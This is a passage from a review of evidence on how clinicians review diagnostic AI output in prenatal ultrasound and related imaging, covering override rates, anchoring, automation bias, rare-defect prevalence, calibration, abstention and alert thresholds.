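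To calculate it, someone traces the inner wall of the chamber on the ultrasound video. The researchers randomly assigned each of 3,495 stored adult examinations from Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles to a first tracing by either software or one of 25 sonographers. One of ten cardiologists then reviewed the full examination with that tracing on the screen and could adjust it.

| | Software traced first | Sonographer traced first |
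|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the result by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Cardiologist changed it at all | 63.2% | 69.4% |
| Average size of change | 2.79 points | 3.77 points |
| Final result more than 5 points from an earlier cardiologist's | 50.1% | 54.5% |
| Median time for cardiologist's review | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |

The first row showed the main outcome, and a change of more than 5 points counted as substantial. The difference was 10.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.7 to 13.2). The software also saved the sonographers a median of about two minutes of tracing per examination.

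After each review, the cardiologists guessed whether the AI or a person had made the first tracing. They were right in 32.3% of cases, wrong in 24.2% and unsure in the rest. The researchers checked the blinding with Bang's index, which subtracts the share of wrong guesses from the share of right ones, so that 0 means perfect blinding. The index was below 0.09 in both arms, well within the usual limit of 0.2.

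Blinding matters because a cardiologist who knew that software had traced the heart might correct the tracing more often out of distrust or less often out of deference, and either would distort the comparison with sonographers. But blinding also removes the behaviour that studies of automation bias measure, since cardiologists can't defer to software when they don't know it did the tracing.

In the trial, the first reading strongly influenced the second, whether it came from software or a sonographer. In the software arm, cardiologists changed the first result by more than 5 points in only 16.8% of cases, but their final results differed by that much from an earlier cardiologist's in 50.1%. In the sonographer arm, the figures were 27.2% and 54.5%. He et al. attribute this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already seen. Because of anchoring, the share of first results left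 unchanged is a poor measure of their accuracy.

The comparison with the earlier cardiologists is less vulnerable to this problem, and it still favours the software, though by only 4.5 points instead of 10.4. The software's tracings were probably somewhat better than the sonographers'. But the trial had no independent measurement of the true ejection fraction, so it can't show what share of the 16.8% were correct overrides or how many of the software's errors the cardiologists left in place.

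The software's advantage disappeared on poor images, where cardiologists changed its results by an average of 4.22 points and the sonographers' by 4.27. The researchers had already excluded 274 examinations because the sonographer could not trace the heart. The overall result may therefore be too optimistic for difficult scans, which ultrasound departments would like help with.

Later research has concentrated on accuracy. A 2026 review, *Reinventing the echocardiography workflow*, describes a pilot study of 40 examinations in which the software's ejection fractions agreed well with cardiologists' reference values. It also describes a validation study of 602 examinations and 23 measurements, in which the software disagreed with individual human readers less than they disagreed with one another. Neither result shows how often cardiologists correct the software when it is wrong.

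### What carries over to the fetal scan

The false reassurance in Taib's experiment is the most directly relevant finding, and the effect could be stronger with prenatal software. Lunit leaves an area unmarked if it finds nothing suspicious there, whereas Sonio Suspect displays "Not Suspected" beside a named abnormality. A sonographer may find an explicit negative result harder to ignore than a missing mark.

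Anchoring probably carries over to prenatal ultrasound too, at least for measurements. Like the cardiologists in EchoNet-RCT, a sonographer who sees an automatic head circumference must decide whether to adjust a number already on the screen. If she stays close to it, her approval adds little evidence that it is correct.

A hurried search does more harm during live scanning, because nobody can later find a fetal defect that the sonographer never filmed. In mammography, a second radiologist can still find a cancer that the first overlooked in the same four mammograms. The cardiologists in EchoNet-RCT also had an advantage here, because they usually had 60 to 120 stored videos from an examination that someone else had completed.

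EchoNet-RCT used video, but it doesn't show whether moving images make the software's errors easier to catch in a fetal scan. Every patient has an ejection fraction, and the cardiologists knew they had to check it, whereas a sonographer has to notice an abnormality she may have no reason to expect.

Breast cancer is about as rare in screening as CHD. PRAIM's radiologists found it in 6.2 of every 1,000 women. But breast radiologists read hundreds of images a week looking for one disease, so they see enough cancers to learn what the software tends to miss. A sonographer looks for many different defects and has little chance to learn this about any one of them.

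The breast trials also show that measuring a change in missed disease requires many affected patients. MASAI had about 420 cancers in its AI arm and 360 in its control arm, found either at screening or as interval cancers, but could not confirm a 12% reduction in interval cancers. FRAIYA is likely to have about 96 affected fetuses in each arm, with many different abnormalities.

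## Why override rates differ between studies and what rare defects change

Six prenatal studies tested clinicians with software that either looks for abnormalities or collects images for a person to check for them. Only two report how often the clinicians corrected the software's errors, and only the AVSD experiment also reports how well they performed on the same images without the software.

| Study | Task | Readers | Abnormal cases | Software alone | Correct override rate | Unassisted baseline on the software's errors | Sensitivity without and with software |
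|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVSD experiment | "Normal" or "AVSD", single images | 10 staff of a fetal heart centre | 50% | 79.8% accurate | 69.3% | 76.1% | 82.7%, 86.6% |
| Sonio Suspect | Any abnormality, single images | 13 physicians | 33% | About 88% accurate | About 26% | Not reported | 54.2%, 88.5% |
| BrightHeart reader study | Eight heart findings, video clips | 14 doctors | 50% | Sensitivity 98.7%, specificity 97.7% (larger test set) | Not reported | Not reported | 78.2%, 93.5% |
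| BrightHeart in New York | Live scans with specialist review | Sonographers and specialists | 1.2% with CHD | Flagged 4 of 4 severe defects | Not reported | Not reported | No comparison group |
| PROMETHEUS | Live scans, software captures and measures | 58 sonographers | 33% with CHD | Makes no diagnosis | Not reported | Not reported | 76.9%, 80.8% (could be chance) |
| London clip study | Remote review of heart clips | 5 specialists | 50% | Makes no diagnosis | Does not apply | Does not apply | 79.2%, 97.5% (includes a second scan) |

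Day and colleagues found a correct override rate in the AVSD experiment about 43 percentage points higher than the rate Morisset and colleagues found for Sonio Suspect. At least five differences between the studies could explain this gap. No prenatal study has varied one of them while keeping the others constant, but the published figures rule out some explanations and make others more likely.

### Harder images explain part of the gap

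Some of the gap could exist even if the software had influenced nobody, because the Sonio readers may already have been worse at judging the images it got wrong. Their accuracy on those images without the software is missing, but it can be roughly estimated. If the images were of average difficulty, readers working alone would have been right on about 73% of them. If they were harder than the rest by the same ratio as in the AVSD experiment, the figure would be about 55%.

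| | AVSD experiment | Sonio, average difficulty | Sonio, harder images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without software | 76% | 73% | 55% |
| Right when software was wrong | 69% | 26% | 26% |
| Accuracy kept | 91% | 35% | 47% |

By these estimates, difficulty accounts for 3 to 21 of the 43 points. It could account for the whole gap only if the Sonio readers, working alone, had been right on about 28% of the images the software got wrong. That seems unlikely, since they were right on 72% of all images. Of the five possible causes, difficulty is the easiest to isolate, because Morisset and colleagues already have the data to replace both estimates with the real figure.

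### Specialists with weak software, generalists with strong software

The AVSD readers worked at a fetal heart centre and were more accurate than their software. The Sonio readers included general obstetricians and radiologists, and their software was much more accurate than they were. Both differences would lead to fewer overrides in the Sonio study.

Their combined effect is clearest when a clinician reading alone would have disagreed with the software. In the AVSD experiment, this happened on about 131 of the 500 images, and the clinician was right on about 77 of them (59%). In the Sonio study, the clinician would have been right in only a fifth to a quarter of such disagreements. A clinician who knew only these track records should have trusted her own reading in the AVSD experiment and the software in the Sonio study. The low override rate in the Sonio study was therefore partly sensible,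 but clinicians still accepted some errors that a well-calibrated reader would have recognised.

This comparison cannot separate the readers' expertise from the software's accuracy, because both determine whether the reader or the software is more likely to be right. It may also understate the Sonio readers' ability once the screen listed the findings to check.

Comparing the trainees with their senior colleagues in the AVSD experiment would isolate the effect of expertise, but Day and colleagues do not report separate override rates for the two groups. The trainees' overall accuracy of 81.0% is compatible with very different override rates. If they accepted the software's right verdicts as often as participants did overall, they corrected about 42% of its errors and their senior colleagues corrected about 81%. If they accepted only 85% of its right verdicts, they corrected about 65% of its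 errors. Morisset and colleagues break down their AUC results by specialty and experience, but not their override rates.

In the mammography experiments, experience offered some protection against wrong advice, but even experienced readers were often wrong after receiving it.

### What the readers knew about the software

Day and colleagues told participants how accurate the software was, so participants could expect about one in five of its results to be wrong. Morisset and colleagues did not tell participants which findings the software covered, and do not mention telling them how accurate it was.

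Knowing that software is fallible can make people check it more carefully. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people searched mammograms more thoroughly and relied less on the software after researchers described it as less accurate. Disclosure could therefore have raised the override rate in the AVSD experiment, but its effect is unknown because everyone in that experiment received the same information. Measuring it would require giving two similar groups the same images and software but different accuracy figures.

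### Choosing between two answers or searching for anything

The AVSD readers had only two possible answers, so guessing at random would have corrected half of the software's errors on average. In the Sonio study, physicians could correct a missed finding only by noticing and naming it themselves, which could explain why they corrected so few misses.

The open task does not explain why physicians left so many false alarms uncorrected, and false alarms made up most of the software's errors. To correct one, a physician only had to leave the finding out of her answer. If the open task were the main cause of the low override rate, physicians should have corrected false alarms much more often than misses, but they corrected them slightly less often (24% of false alarms against 30% of misses).

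The scoring may have lowered the override rate for false alarms in the Sonio study. The Sonio readers rated their confidence from 1 to 10, but the analysis of overrides apparently treated any finding they reported as present, whatever the rating. A physician who repeated a false alarm with a confidence of 2 would then have counted as following the software, despite her doubt. The AVSD readers could not express doubt in this way.

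A higher override rate did not lead to better final answers. For every 100 images, the AVSD readers left about 6 software errors uncorrected and rejected about 7 correct results, for a total of 13 or 14 mistakes. The Sonio readers left about 9 errors uncorrected but rejected only 3 or 4 correct results, for a total of about 12. The tasks were too different for this to show which group did better, but a hospital that chose software by its override rate alone could easily make a poor choice.

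### Ten thousand scans and 50 heart defects

Both override rates come from test sets with far more abnormal cases than a screening clinic sees. For example, a hypothetical department might perform 10,000 anomaly scans, of which only 50 are of fetuses with serious heart defects.

Zelop, Lam-Rachlin and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Fetal Ultrasound Findings*, measured a sensitivity of 0.987 and a specificity of 0.977 for BrightHeart's software. At those rates, the software would flag about 49 of the 50 affected fetuses and 229 of the 9,950 others. The positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flags that are right, depends on the sensitivity s, the specificity c and the share of fetuses affected, π:

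PPV = πs / [πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)]

With π = 0.005, the PPV is about 18%. In a test set where half the cases are abnormal, the same software has a PPV of about 98%. The calculation can be repeated with the pooled results that D'Alberti and colleagues give for software that looks for a mixture of heart defects, a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90:

| | BrightHeart's software | Pooled studies |
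|---|---|---|
| True flags | 49 | 43 |
| False flags | 229 | 995 |
| Share of flags that are right | 18% | 4% |
| Share right if half the cases are abnormal | 98% | 89% |
| Scans per missed defect | About 15,000 | About 1,300 |

The estimate that 18% of flags are correct is realistic, since about 13% of the software's alerts in the New York clinic were correct. The estimate of one miss in 15,000 scans is less certain because it relies on a sensitivity of 0.987, which is for suspicious findings rather than the defects themselves. The software wrongly cleared five of the 280 examinations with severe defects, which would mean one missed defect in about 11,000 scans.

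Even if the software missed only one defect in 11,000 scans, an individual clinician would almost never see a miss. With BrightHeart's published accuracy, a sonographer who performs 1,000 anomaly scans a year would see about 28 flags a year, five of them correct, and one missed defect every 15 years. England performs about 540,000 anomaly scans a year, if the quarter covered by the government's screening figures was typical. The software would miss about 35 serious heart defects a year nationwide, too few for anyone to learn from experience what its misses look like.

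### Rejecting most flags but keeping the true ones

In a test set where half the cases are abnormal, a reader who accepts every flag is right about 98% of the time, so deferring to the software barely lowers her score. If she did the same in the hypothetical department, she would refer 229 unaffected fetuses to specialists. In clinical practice, she must reject about four flags in five while still accepting the true ones.

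The override rates from the two experiments give an idea of the trade-off, though clinicians would probably behave differently with so few true flags:

| Clinicians' response to flags | Unaffected fetuses referred (of 229) | Defects lost by rejecting a true flag (of 49) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every flag | 229 | 0 |
| As in the Sonio study | About 174 | About 3 |
| As in the AVSD experiment | About 66 | About 5 |

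If clinicians followed the pattern in either experiment while using very accurate software, they would lose more defects by rejecting correct flags than by trusting the software when it missed one, because it would miss fewer than one defect in 10,000 scans. This is the reverse of the usual worry about automation bias, and published studies tend to leave out these wrongful overrides. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), reporting on the NHS experiment with Lunit, warns that a result with no flags may be the most dangerous for missed cancers. That warning applies better to software with the pooled accuracy, which would miss seven or eight of the 50 heart defects.

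Clinicians might respond to frequent false alarms by rejecting even more true flags, but people can also err the other way and recall too many healthy patients. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?*, a 2022 study of computer-aided detection (CAD), the older mammography software, found that participants without medical training recalled patients at high rates even when the probability of cancer was at or near zero. If sonographers also overlooked how rare heart defects are, they would pass most of the false flags on to specialist clinics.

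### Experiments on rare targets

People miss more targets when the targets are rare. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which people looked for tools among overlapping objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but up to 30% when only 1% did. Eye-tracking research suggests that people often give up before looking at the target. They also become less willing to call an ambiguous object a target.

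Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested this in a working hospital. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast-screening service's ordinary workload, raising the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. One of 14 radiologists read each added mammogram once. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session, knowing it was a test.

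| | Ordinary work, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal mammograms flagged | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 cancers in ordinary work, but all six readers found seven of them in the test. The mammograms had computer-aided detection (CAD) overlays, so rarity apparently mattered even with this help. Interruptions and time pressure in the clinic could also have contributed to the misses. Evans and colleagues argue that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed they were looking after real patients.

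Signal detection theory can help separate reluctance to report cancer from a poorer ability to recognise it. It measures that ability as

d′ = z(share of cancers found) − z(share of normal cases flagged)

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. This gives 1.79 for the test session and 1.37 for ordinary work. If the radiologists had only become more reluctant, they would have flagged about 10% of the normal mammograms in the clinic, not 20%. They may therefore have searched less well too. But the difference is only five of 50 mammograms, so it could be chance.

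Other research has found little effect of rarity. Kunar and colleagues cite a chest X-ray experiment in which changing the share of abnormal cases barely affected AUC. Evans and colleagues point out that AUC measures only how well readers rank the cases, so it can stay the same while readers become more reluctant to report disease. AUC was also the main outcome in the Sonio and BrightHeart reader studies, so doctors in a clinic could achieve the same AUC and still miss more defects.

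When software flags some scans, defects are more common in the flagged group and rarer in the rest. In the example of 10,000 scans, one fetus in 200 has a serious heart defect, but the proportion is about one in six among the flagged scans and about one in 15,000 among the others. If fetal scans follow the same pattern as these experiments, a flag should make the clinician search more carefully, but she would have less reason to search the unflagged scans well than she had without the software.

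Two laboratory studies combined rare targets with faulty software. In *Worse in real life* (Drew, Guthrie and Reback, 2020), students looked for a letter T among similar shapes and were more likely to miss it if the software had missed it too. According to AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, this effect was stronger when 10% of the images contained a target than when 50% did.

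Patterson and Kunar asked 152 people without medical training to search mammograms, 10% of which contained a simulated cancer. The software flagged 20 of the 30 cancers and 90 of the 270 normal images, so 18% of its flags were right, the same share as in the prenatal example. Participants missed more cancers when the software had not flagged them and raised more false alarms when it had flagged a normal image. But they evidently rejected many of the false flags, because on average between 61% and 68% of the images they called cancerous did contain a cancer. People can therefore filter out false flags when the target is easy to recognise. The study had no condition without software, so it did not measure how many of the unflagged cancers people would have missed anyway.

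### Experiments on rare software failures

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied how well people notice failures in an automated system that usually works. Forty people each used a flight simulator for four half-hour sessions, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions. The system's reliability stayed constant at a high or low level for some participants and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others.

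After about 20 minutes, participants with the steady system were substantially worse at noticing malfunctions that it had missed. When watching for malfunctions was their only task, participants noticed them very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Reader studies are closer to this easier condition than live scanning is, because clinicians in reader studies only judge images.

Highly reliable systems may become harder to supervise over time. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004) found that people got worse at monitoring such systems in a flight simulation as they gained experience. One of its experiments included a single failure in three sessions. People trusted more reliable systems more, and those with more trust monitored less well. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people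 detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the work manually.

None of these participants was examining a fetus, and the failures they encountered were far more frequent than those of accurate screening software. Failures were also far more frequent in the prenatal reader studies. The software missed a defect in about one in 15 images in the AVSD experiment and one in 32 in the Sonio study, compared with about one in 15,000 scans in the screening example.

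## Design choices that affect whether reviewers catch errors

A sonographer who sees a software miss once in many years gets almost no practice at catching one. Whether she catches it depends partly on when the software shows its result, what it displays alongside, how readily it raises an alert, and what happens when she disagrees. Researchers have tested a few of these design choices on fetal images, but most of the evidence about wrong outputs comes from other areas of medicine.

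### Judging before or after seeing the result

In concurrent reading, the clinician sees the software's output from the start, while in second reading she records a judgment first. *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography* describes another arrangement, first reading, in which the clinician examines only the candidates the software has picked out. She therefore has little chance of finding anything the software missed.

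Concurrent reading, in which clinicians see the AI's output while interpreting the scan, encourages them to anchor on that output. Second reading, in which they see it only after reaching their own answer, should reduce this, although they may then defend their answer against a correct AI result.

The best prenatal comparison is a randomised trial of PAICS, Chinese software that classifies fetal brain images as normal or as one of nine abnormal patterns. In *Deep learning system improved detection efficacy of fetal intracranial malformations* (2023), Lin, Zhou and colleagues gave 709 images and video clips to 36 sonographers from 32 hospitals. Each sonographer read a third of them unaided, a third with PAICS as a concurrent reader and a third with PAICS as a second reader.

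| | Unaided | Concurrent reading | Second reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all 36 sonographers | 73% | 80% | 82% |
| More than 10 years' experience | 76% | 81% | 84% |
| 5 to 10 years | 74% | 82% | 84% |
| 2 to 4 years | 69% | 78% | 79% |
| Median time per image or clip | 6 seconds | 7 seconds | 11 seconds |

Lin and colleagues decided in advance that a difference of 3 percentage points would matter. Second reading beat concurrent reading by only 2 points, so they recommended concurrent reading as more efficient. The 2-point difference was statistically significant, but their test treated repeated readings by the same people as independent, which overstates the certainty. A department could still decide that second reading is worth the extra time, since 4 more seconds on each of 13 standard planes would add less than a minute to an anomaly scan.

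In second reading, the sonographers' first answers were about as accurate as their unaided ones. Knowing that help was coming evidently didn't make them careless, at least during a test.

The trial provides less evidence about catching errors. Lin and colleagues do not give separate results for images that PAICS misread, although second reading produced the data to do so, with 8,508 pairs of answers from before and after the sonographer saw the output. The rise in accuracy implies that changes from wrong to right outnumbered changes from right to wrong by roughly 770. In earlier tests, PAICS alone had been right on 96% of images from the hospitals where it was developed and 82% from another hospital, so the trial does not clearly show that sonographers with PAICS do better than PAICS alone. Only 14% of the images and clips were normal, so the trial is a poor guide to false reassurance in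 screening.

A study of dog X-rays gives more direct evidence about wrong outputs. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays for 33 possible findings each. One group saw the software's answers from the start, and the other saw them after recording provisional answers. The second group agreed with the software less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised their provisional answers, found the software less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the software. They took about as long as the first group.

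Second reading therefore led these radiologists to reject more of the software's bad advice, but also some of its good advice. The group that followed the software more closely did only marginally better, even though the software was more accurate than the radiologists, because that group also agreed with more of its errors. For critical or life-threatening findings, the order made very little difference.

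The sonographers in the PAICS trial changed far more answers than the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because of the screen design. PAICS users had to enter a final diagnosis after seeing the AI output. The radiologists could leave 33 answers as they were, and reopening them took effort. If this difference in design explains the result, second reading works better when the software requires a new final answer.

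Live scanning makes it harder to control whether clinicians consult the software before or after making their own judgment, but one obstetrician in Copenhagen used it for a second reading without being prompted. In *Testing of Deep Learning Model in Real World Clinical Setting* (Wong, Ngo and colleagues, 2024), the obstetrician, a sonographer and four medical students tried software that recognises standard planes during real scans. The obstetrician saved images based on their own judgment, then reviewed them with the software's assessments and chose the best for the report. The students moved the probe around blindly until the software indicated a standard plane.

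A department could combine the two arrangements by having the software prompt the sonographer about missing views throughout the scan, but show its assessment of whether the heart is normal only after she has recorded hers. Delaying the assessment would be even easier for the remote experts in the clip-review workflow that Day and colleagues tested, since they have no patient waiting. It would also give the department an unassisted baseline for every case, which concurrent reading does not.

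### Combining two opinions by formula

After second reading, someone has to settle any disagreement. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound*, did this with fixed weights. Their software estimates the probability that the brain's corpus callosum is missing. They combined this with a confidence score from the clinician:

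- Junior clinicians: final score = 0.7 × software + 0.3 × clinician
- Senior clinicians: final score = 0.5 × software + 0.5 × clinician

For example, the software might put the probability of a missing corpus callosum at 0.2 when the clinician, correctly, puts it at 0.9. If the clinician is junior, the software's estimate has a weight of 0.7 and hers 0.3, so the final score is 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41. If she is senior, the two estimates have equal weight and the score is 0.10 + 0.45 = 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the senior clinician overrides the software, although both saw the same thing and were equally sure of it.

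The example assumes a cut-off, which Li and colleagues do not state, and it assumes that the clinician's score is the probability of an abnormality. They describe that score as "subjective certainty", which may mean something else. But the formula would hardly make sense if it did, because a clinician who was 90% certain that the brain was normal would push the result towards "abnormal".

Under the same assumptions, a junior clinician often cannot change the result. If the software's probability of an abnormality is below 0.29, the final score stays under 0.5 even when she is completely certain that there is one. If it is 0.71 or higher, the result is abnormal even when she is completely certain that the brain is normal. Neural networks tend to produce extreme probabilities, so her judgement could have no effect on the result for most images. With a senior clinician, the result follows whichever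 of the two is more certain, which again favours an overconfident network.

The clinician in this arrangement can avoid automation bias by forming her opinion without seeing the software's, but the formula still overrides her opinion. Giving more weight to the more accurate party makes sense on average, but fixed weights don't reflect which party is right about a given image.

Averaging also hides disagreement between the clinician and the software. A final score of 0.41 could mean that both rated the image as slightly reassuring, or that the clinician was nearly sure of a serious abnormality and the software missed it. A department could preserve this information by sending every large disagreement for a repeat scan or another opinion.

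The evidence that the formula improves diagnosis is weak. Li and colleagues report that senior clinicians' accuracy rose from 96.8% to 98.1%, or about one case in 100. They describe a test on 50 fetuses with a missing corpus callosum and 50 without, but their two datasets contain only 54 affected fetuses, and they had used 36 of those to train the software. At least 32 of the 50 must therefore have been training cases, on which software usually does better than on new ones. They also report a sensitivity of 97.62% on an external dataset with three affected fetuses, but sensitivity on three cases can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

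### True explanations for wrong answers

An explanation should help a clinician reject a wrong answer by showing her that the reasoning is bad. In the AVSD experiment, heat maps didn't do this reliably. An experiment on chest X-rays shows that written explanations can also mislead.

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant assessed 80 X-rays, and the software suggested one finding for each, such as pneumonia. The researchers chose the cases so that 70% of the suggestions were correct. Participants saw the suggestion alone for 20 X-rays, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20 and with both for 20.

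Three radiologists had rated how much of the information in each explanation was clinically correct. An explanation could be mostly correct even when the software's suggestion was wrong. For example, it might accurately describe a shadow in the lung but wrongly attribute it to bleeding. In such cases, participants who saw a written explanation were 10.1% more likely to agree with the software than those who saw none. They could see that the description matched the image, which may have made the conclusion seem sound too.

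Participants liked the written explanations best. They judged the software with heat maps to be 17% less accurate than the software with text, though both were equally accurate. But when the software's suggestion was wrong, their own accuracy was 6.2% lower with text than with heat maps, and 7.3% lower than with both. The combination helped most when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, probably because a badly placed heat map can reveal that a plausible sentence is wrong. Participants took 43 seconds per X-ray with the combination, compared with 36 with no explanation.

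If a hospital chose between products by asking staff which explanations they preferred, it could easily choose the one that made errors hardest to catch. Developers of prenatal software have rarely tested for this. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* found explanations in 63 of 78 studies, but only four had evidence from users that the explanations improved trust calibration or decisions.

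Explanations may work better for image quality than for diagnosis. The Copenhagen software listed which anatomical landmarks were present and which were missing. Those landmarks define a standard plane, so a user who sees that the list is wrong knows the assessment is wrong too. A description of a shadow doesn't determine a diagnosis in the same way. Only two students in the pilot saw the list, too few to test this idea. One found it helpful and the other was neutral.

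### Why a miscalibrated confidence score misleads

Clinicians use a confidence score to decide how much weight to give a result, so an inaccurate score does harm if they can't tell it is wrong. Suppose a clinician is 90% sure that a heart is normal and the software reports 98% confidence that it is abnormal. If both figures are accurate, she should defer to the software. But according to the same review of plane classification, software that reports 98% confidence can be right less than 80% of the time on images unlike those used in training. In that case her own judgment was more reliable, and the score led her to abandon it.

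To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort predictions into groups with similar confidence and average the gaps between each group's confidence and its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and N is the total. The median was 0.08 on data like the training data and 0.17 on unfamiliar data. These figures come from software that identifies standard planes, a simpler task than diagnosis, and only 19 of the 78 studies reported calibration at all.

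Temperature scaling, the correction used in the AVSD experiment, reduced calibration error by a median of 56%. But a correction fitted on one hospital's images may not suit another's. Only 18 of the studies included images from more than three manufacturers, so a department that changes its machines would be wise to recheck the model's confidence scores.

A low calibration error can also be nearly meaningless in screening. If software labels every one of 1,000 hearts "normal, 99% confident" when five are abnormal, it is right 99.5% of the time and its calibration error is only 0.005, yet it has missed every abnormal heart. Developers need to report calibration separately for abnormal hearts and for images near the software's threshold between "normal" and "abnormal".

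### When the software gives no answer

Software can also withhold answers that are likely to be wrong. Researchers call this abstention or selective prediction, and they plot the error rate against coverage, the share of images the software answers. The best plane-recognition systems in the review had an error rate below 1% at 80% coverage. On 1,000 images, such a system would answer 800, make fewer than eight errors and leave 200 to the sonographer.

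Developers often assume that the sonographer would judge those 200 as well as she would without software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption outside prenatal care in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients with severe breathing problems and asked how they would treat them. The software predicted whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of the three. Some clinicians saw all of its predictions. Others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to mislead.

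| | No software | Wrong predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions stopped false alarms from leading clinicians to give unnecessary treatment. But clinicians failed to give needed treatment as often when the software abstained as when it displayed wrong predictions. Some may have taken the missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, and others may have concentrated on the conditions for which the software gave a result.

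The experiment favoured abstention, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction. Real software could not identify all of its wrong predictions, so it would show some of them. On the other hand, the clinicians always read their three cases without software first, so tiredness may have contributed to the later errors. The overall difference between 62% and 55% could also be due to chance, though the rise in missed treatment was statistically significant.

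The same problem could arise with prenatal software that reports several findings at once. A sonographer might see "Not Suspected" beside one finding and "Can't be Analyzed" beside another, and think the heart is normal. The reader study by Morisset and colleagues can't show how physicians respond when software abstains on a heart defect, because Sonio Suspect could abstain only on reversed organs.

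Ultrasound has an advantage over a written case because the sonographer can respond to an abstention by getting a better view. "Film the outflow tracts again" gives her something to do, whereas "can't be analysed" can be mistaken for reassurance. But frequent abstention can cause delays, as happened with an eye-screening system Wong and colleagues cite, which refused 21% of images in a real clinic even though human readers found them acceptable.

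### Which errors the reviewer can still correct

Most diagnostic software calculates a score and raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold turns some misses into correct alerts but also causes more false alarms. Reviewers are more likely to correct a false alarm than a miss, because an alert shows them where to look, whereas after a miss nothing on the screen prompts them to look again.

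This is an argument for a low threshold, but only if reviewers really do reject false alarms. Suppose that lowering the threshold adds k false alerts for each extra correct one. Clinicians reject a share o of the false alerts and accept a share a of the correct ones, and they would have found a share u of the same defects without any alert. The number of unnecessary referrals for each extra defect detected is then

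k × (1 − o) / (a − u)

If k is 20, a is 0.9 and u is 0.5, the number of unnecessary referrals for each extra defect found depends heavily on o, the share of false alarms that clinicians reject. Clinicians who rejected 24%, as in the Sonio study, would make 38 unnecessary referrals per extra defect. Those who rejected 71%, as specialists did with the bare verdict in the AVSD experiment, would make about 14. The same software might therefore need a higher threshold in a general clinic than in a specialist centre. The formula probably makes low thresholds look better than they are, since clinicians who see many false alarms may start to reject more of the correct alerts.

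Studies of other scans also suggest that inexperienced readers are worse at dismissing false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated scans without an aneurysm as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 of 30 when it had raised a false alarm. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 19 of 30 either way. In *Concurrent AI-human interaction in prostate cancer MRI interpretation*, trainees rated cancer as more likely when they had AI help, though this did not significantly change the diagnostic categories they assigned.

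A badly chosen threshold can lower final accuracy even when reviewers are good at correcting errors. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers whose first reader was software with those whose first reader was a person. When the first reading was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was software. Yet final accuracy was lower with software, 80.8% against 85.0%, because the software raised too many false alarms at the chosen threshold. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the software had correctly flagged.

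Developers often choose a threshold that suits the software alone. A common method, which the developers of the veterinary software used as one step, is to maximise Youden's J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1). This gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. In a screening population where 1 fetus in 200 has a serious heart defect, gaining a point of sensitivity finds an extra half a defect per 10,000 scans on average, while losing a point of specificity adds about 100 false alarms. Maximising J can therefore add up to 199 false alarms for each extra defect found, compared with up to one in a test set where half the cases are abnormal.

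*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of eye photographs, recommends treating the threshold as an adjustable part of the workflow. Sensitive software may suit readers who are reluctant to call an image abnormal, as the Sonio physicians were when they worked alone. The study also points out that a further reader who settles disagreements can't correct a mistake that the software and the other readers all make, because that reader never sees the case.

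### Practice on the software's mistakes

Training could show sonographers the software errors they almost never see at work. A department could mix scans that its software had misread with scans it had read correctly, and tell sonographers the right answer after each case. They might learn, for instance, that the software raises false alarms about the outflow tracts but hardly ever about the size of the heart.

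It is plausible but poorly tested that practising on the software's errors helps reviewers catch them. None of the reader studies of PAICS, Sonio Suspect, BrightHeart's software or AVSD compared people who had practised this way with people who hadn't. Lin and colleagues trained every sonographer to use PAICS before the test, so their trial can't show the training's effect.

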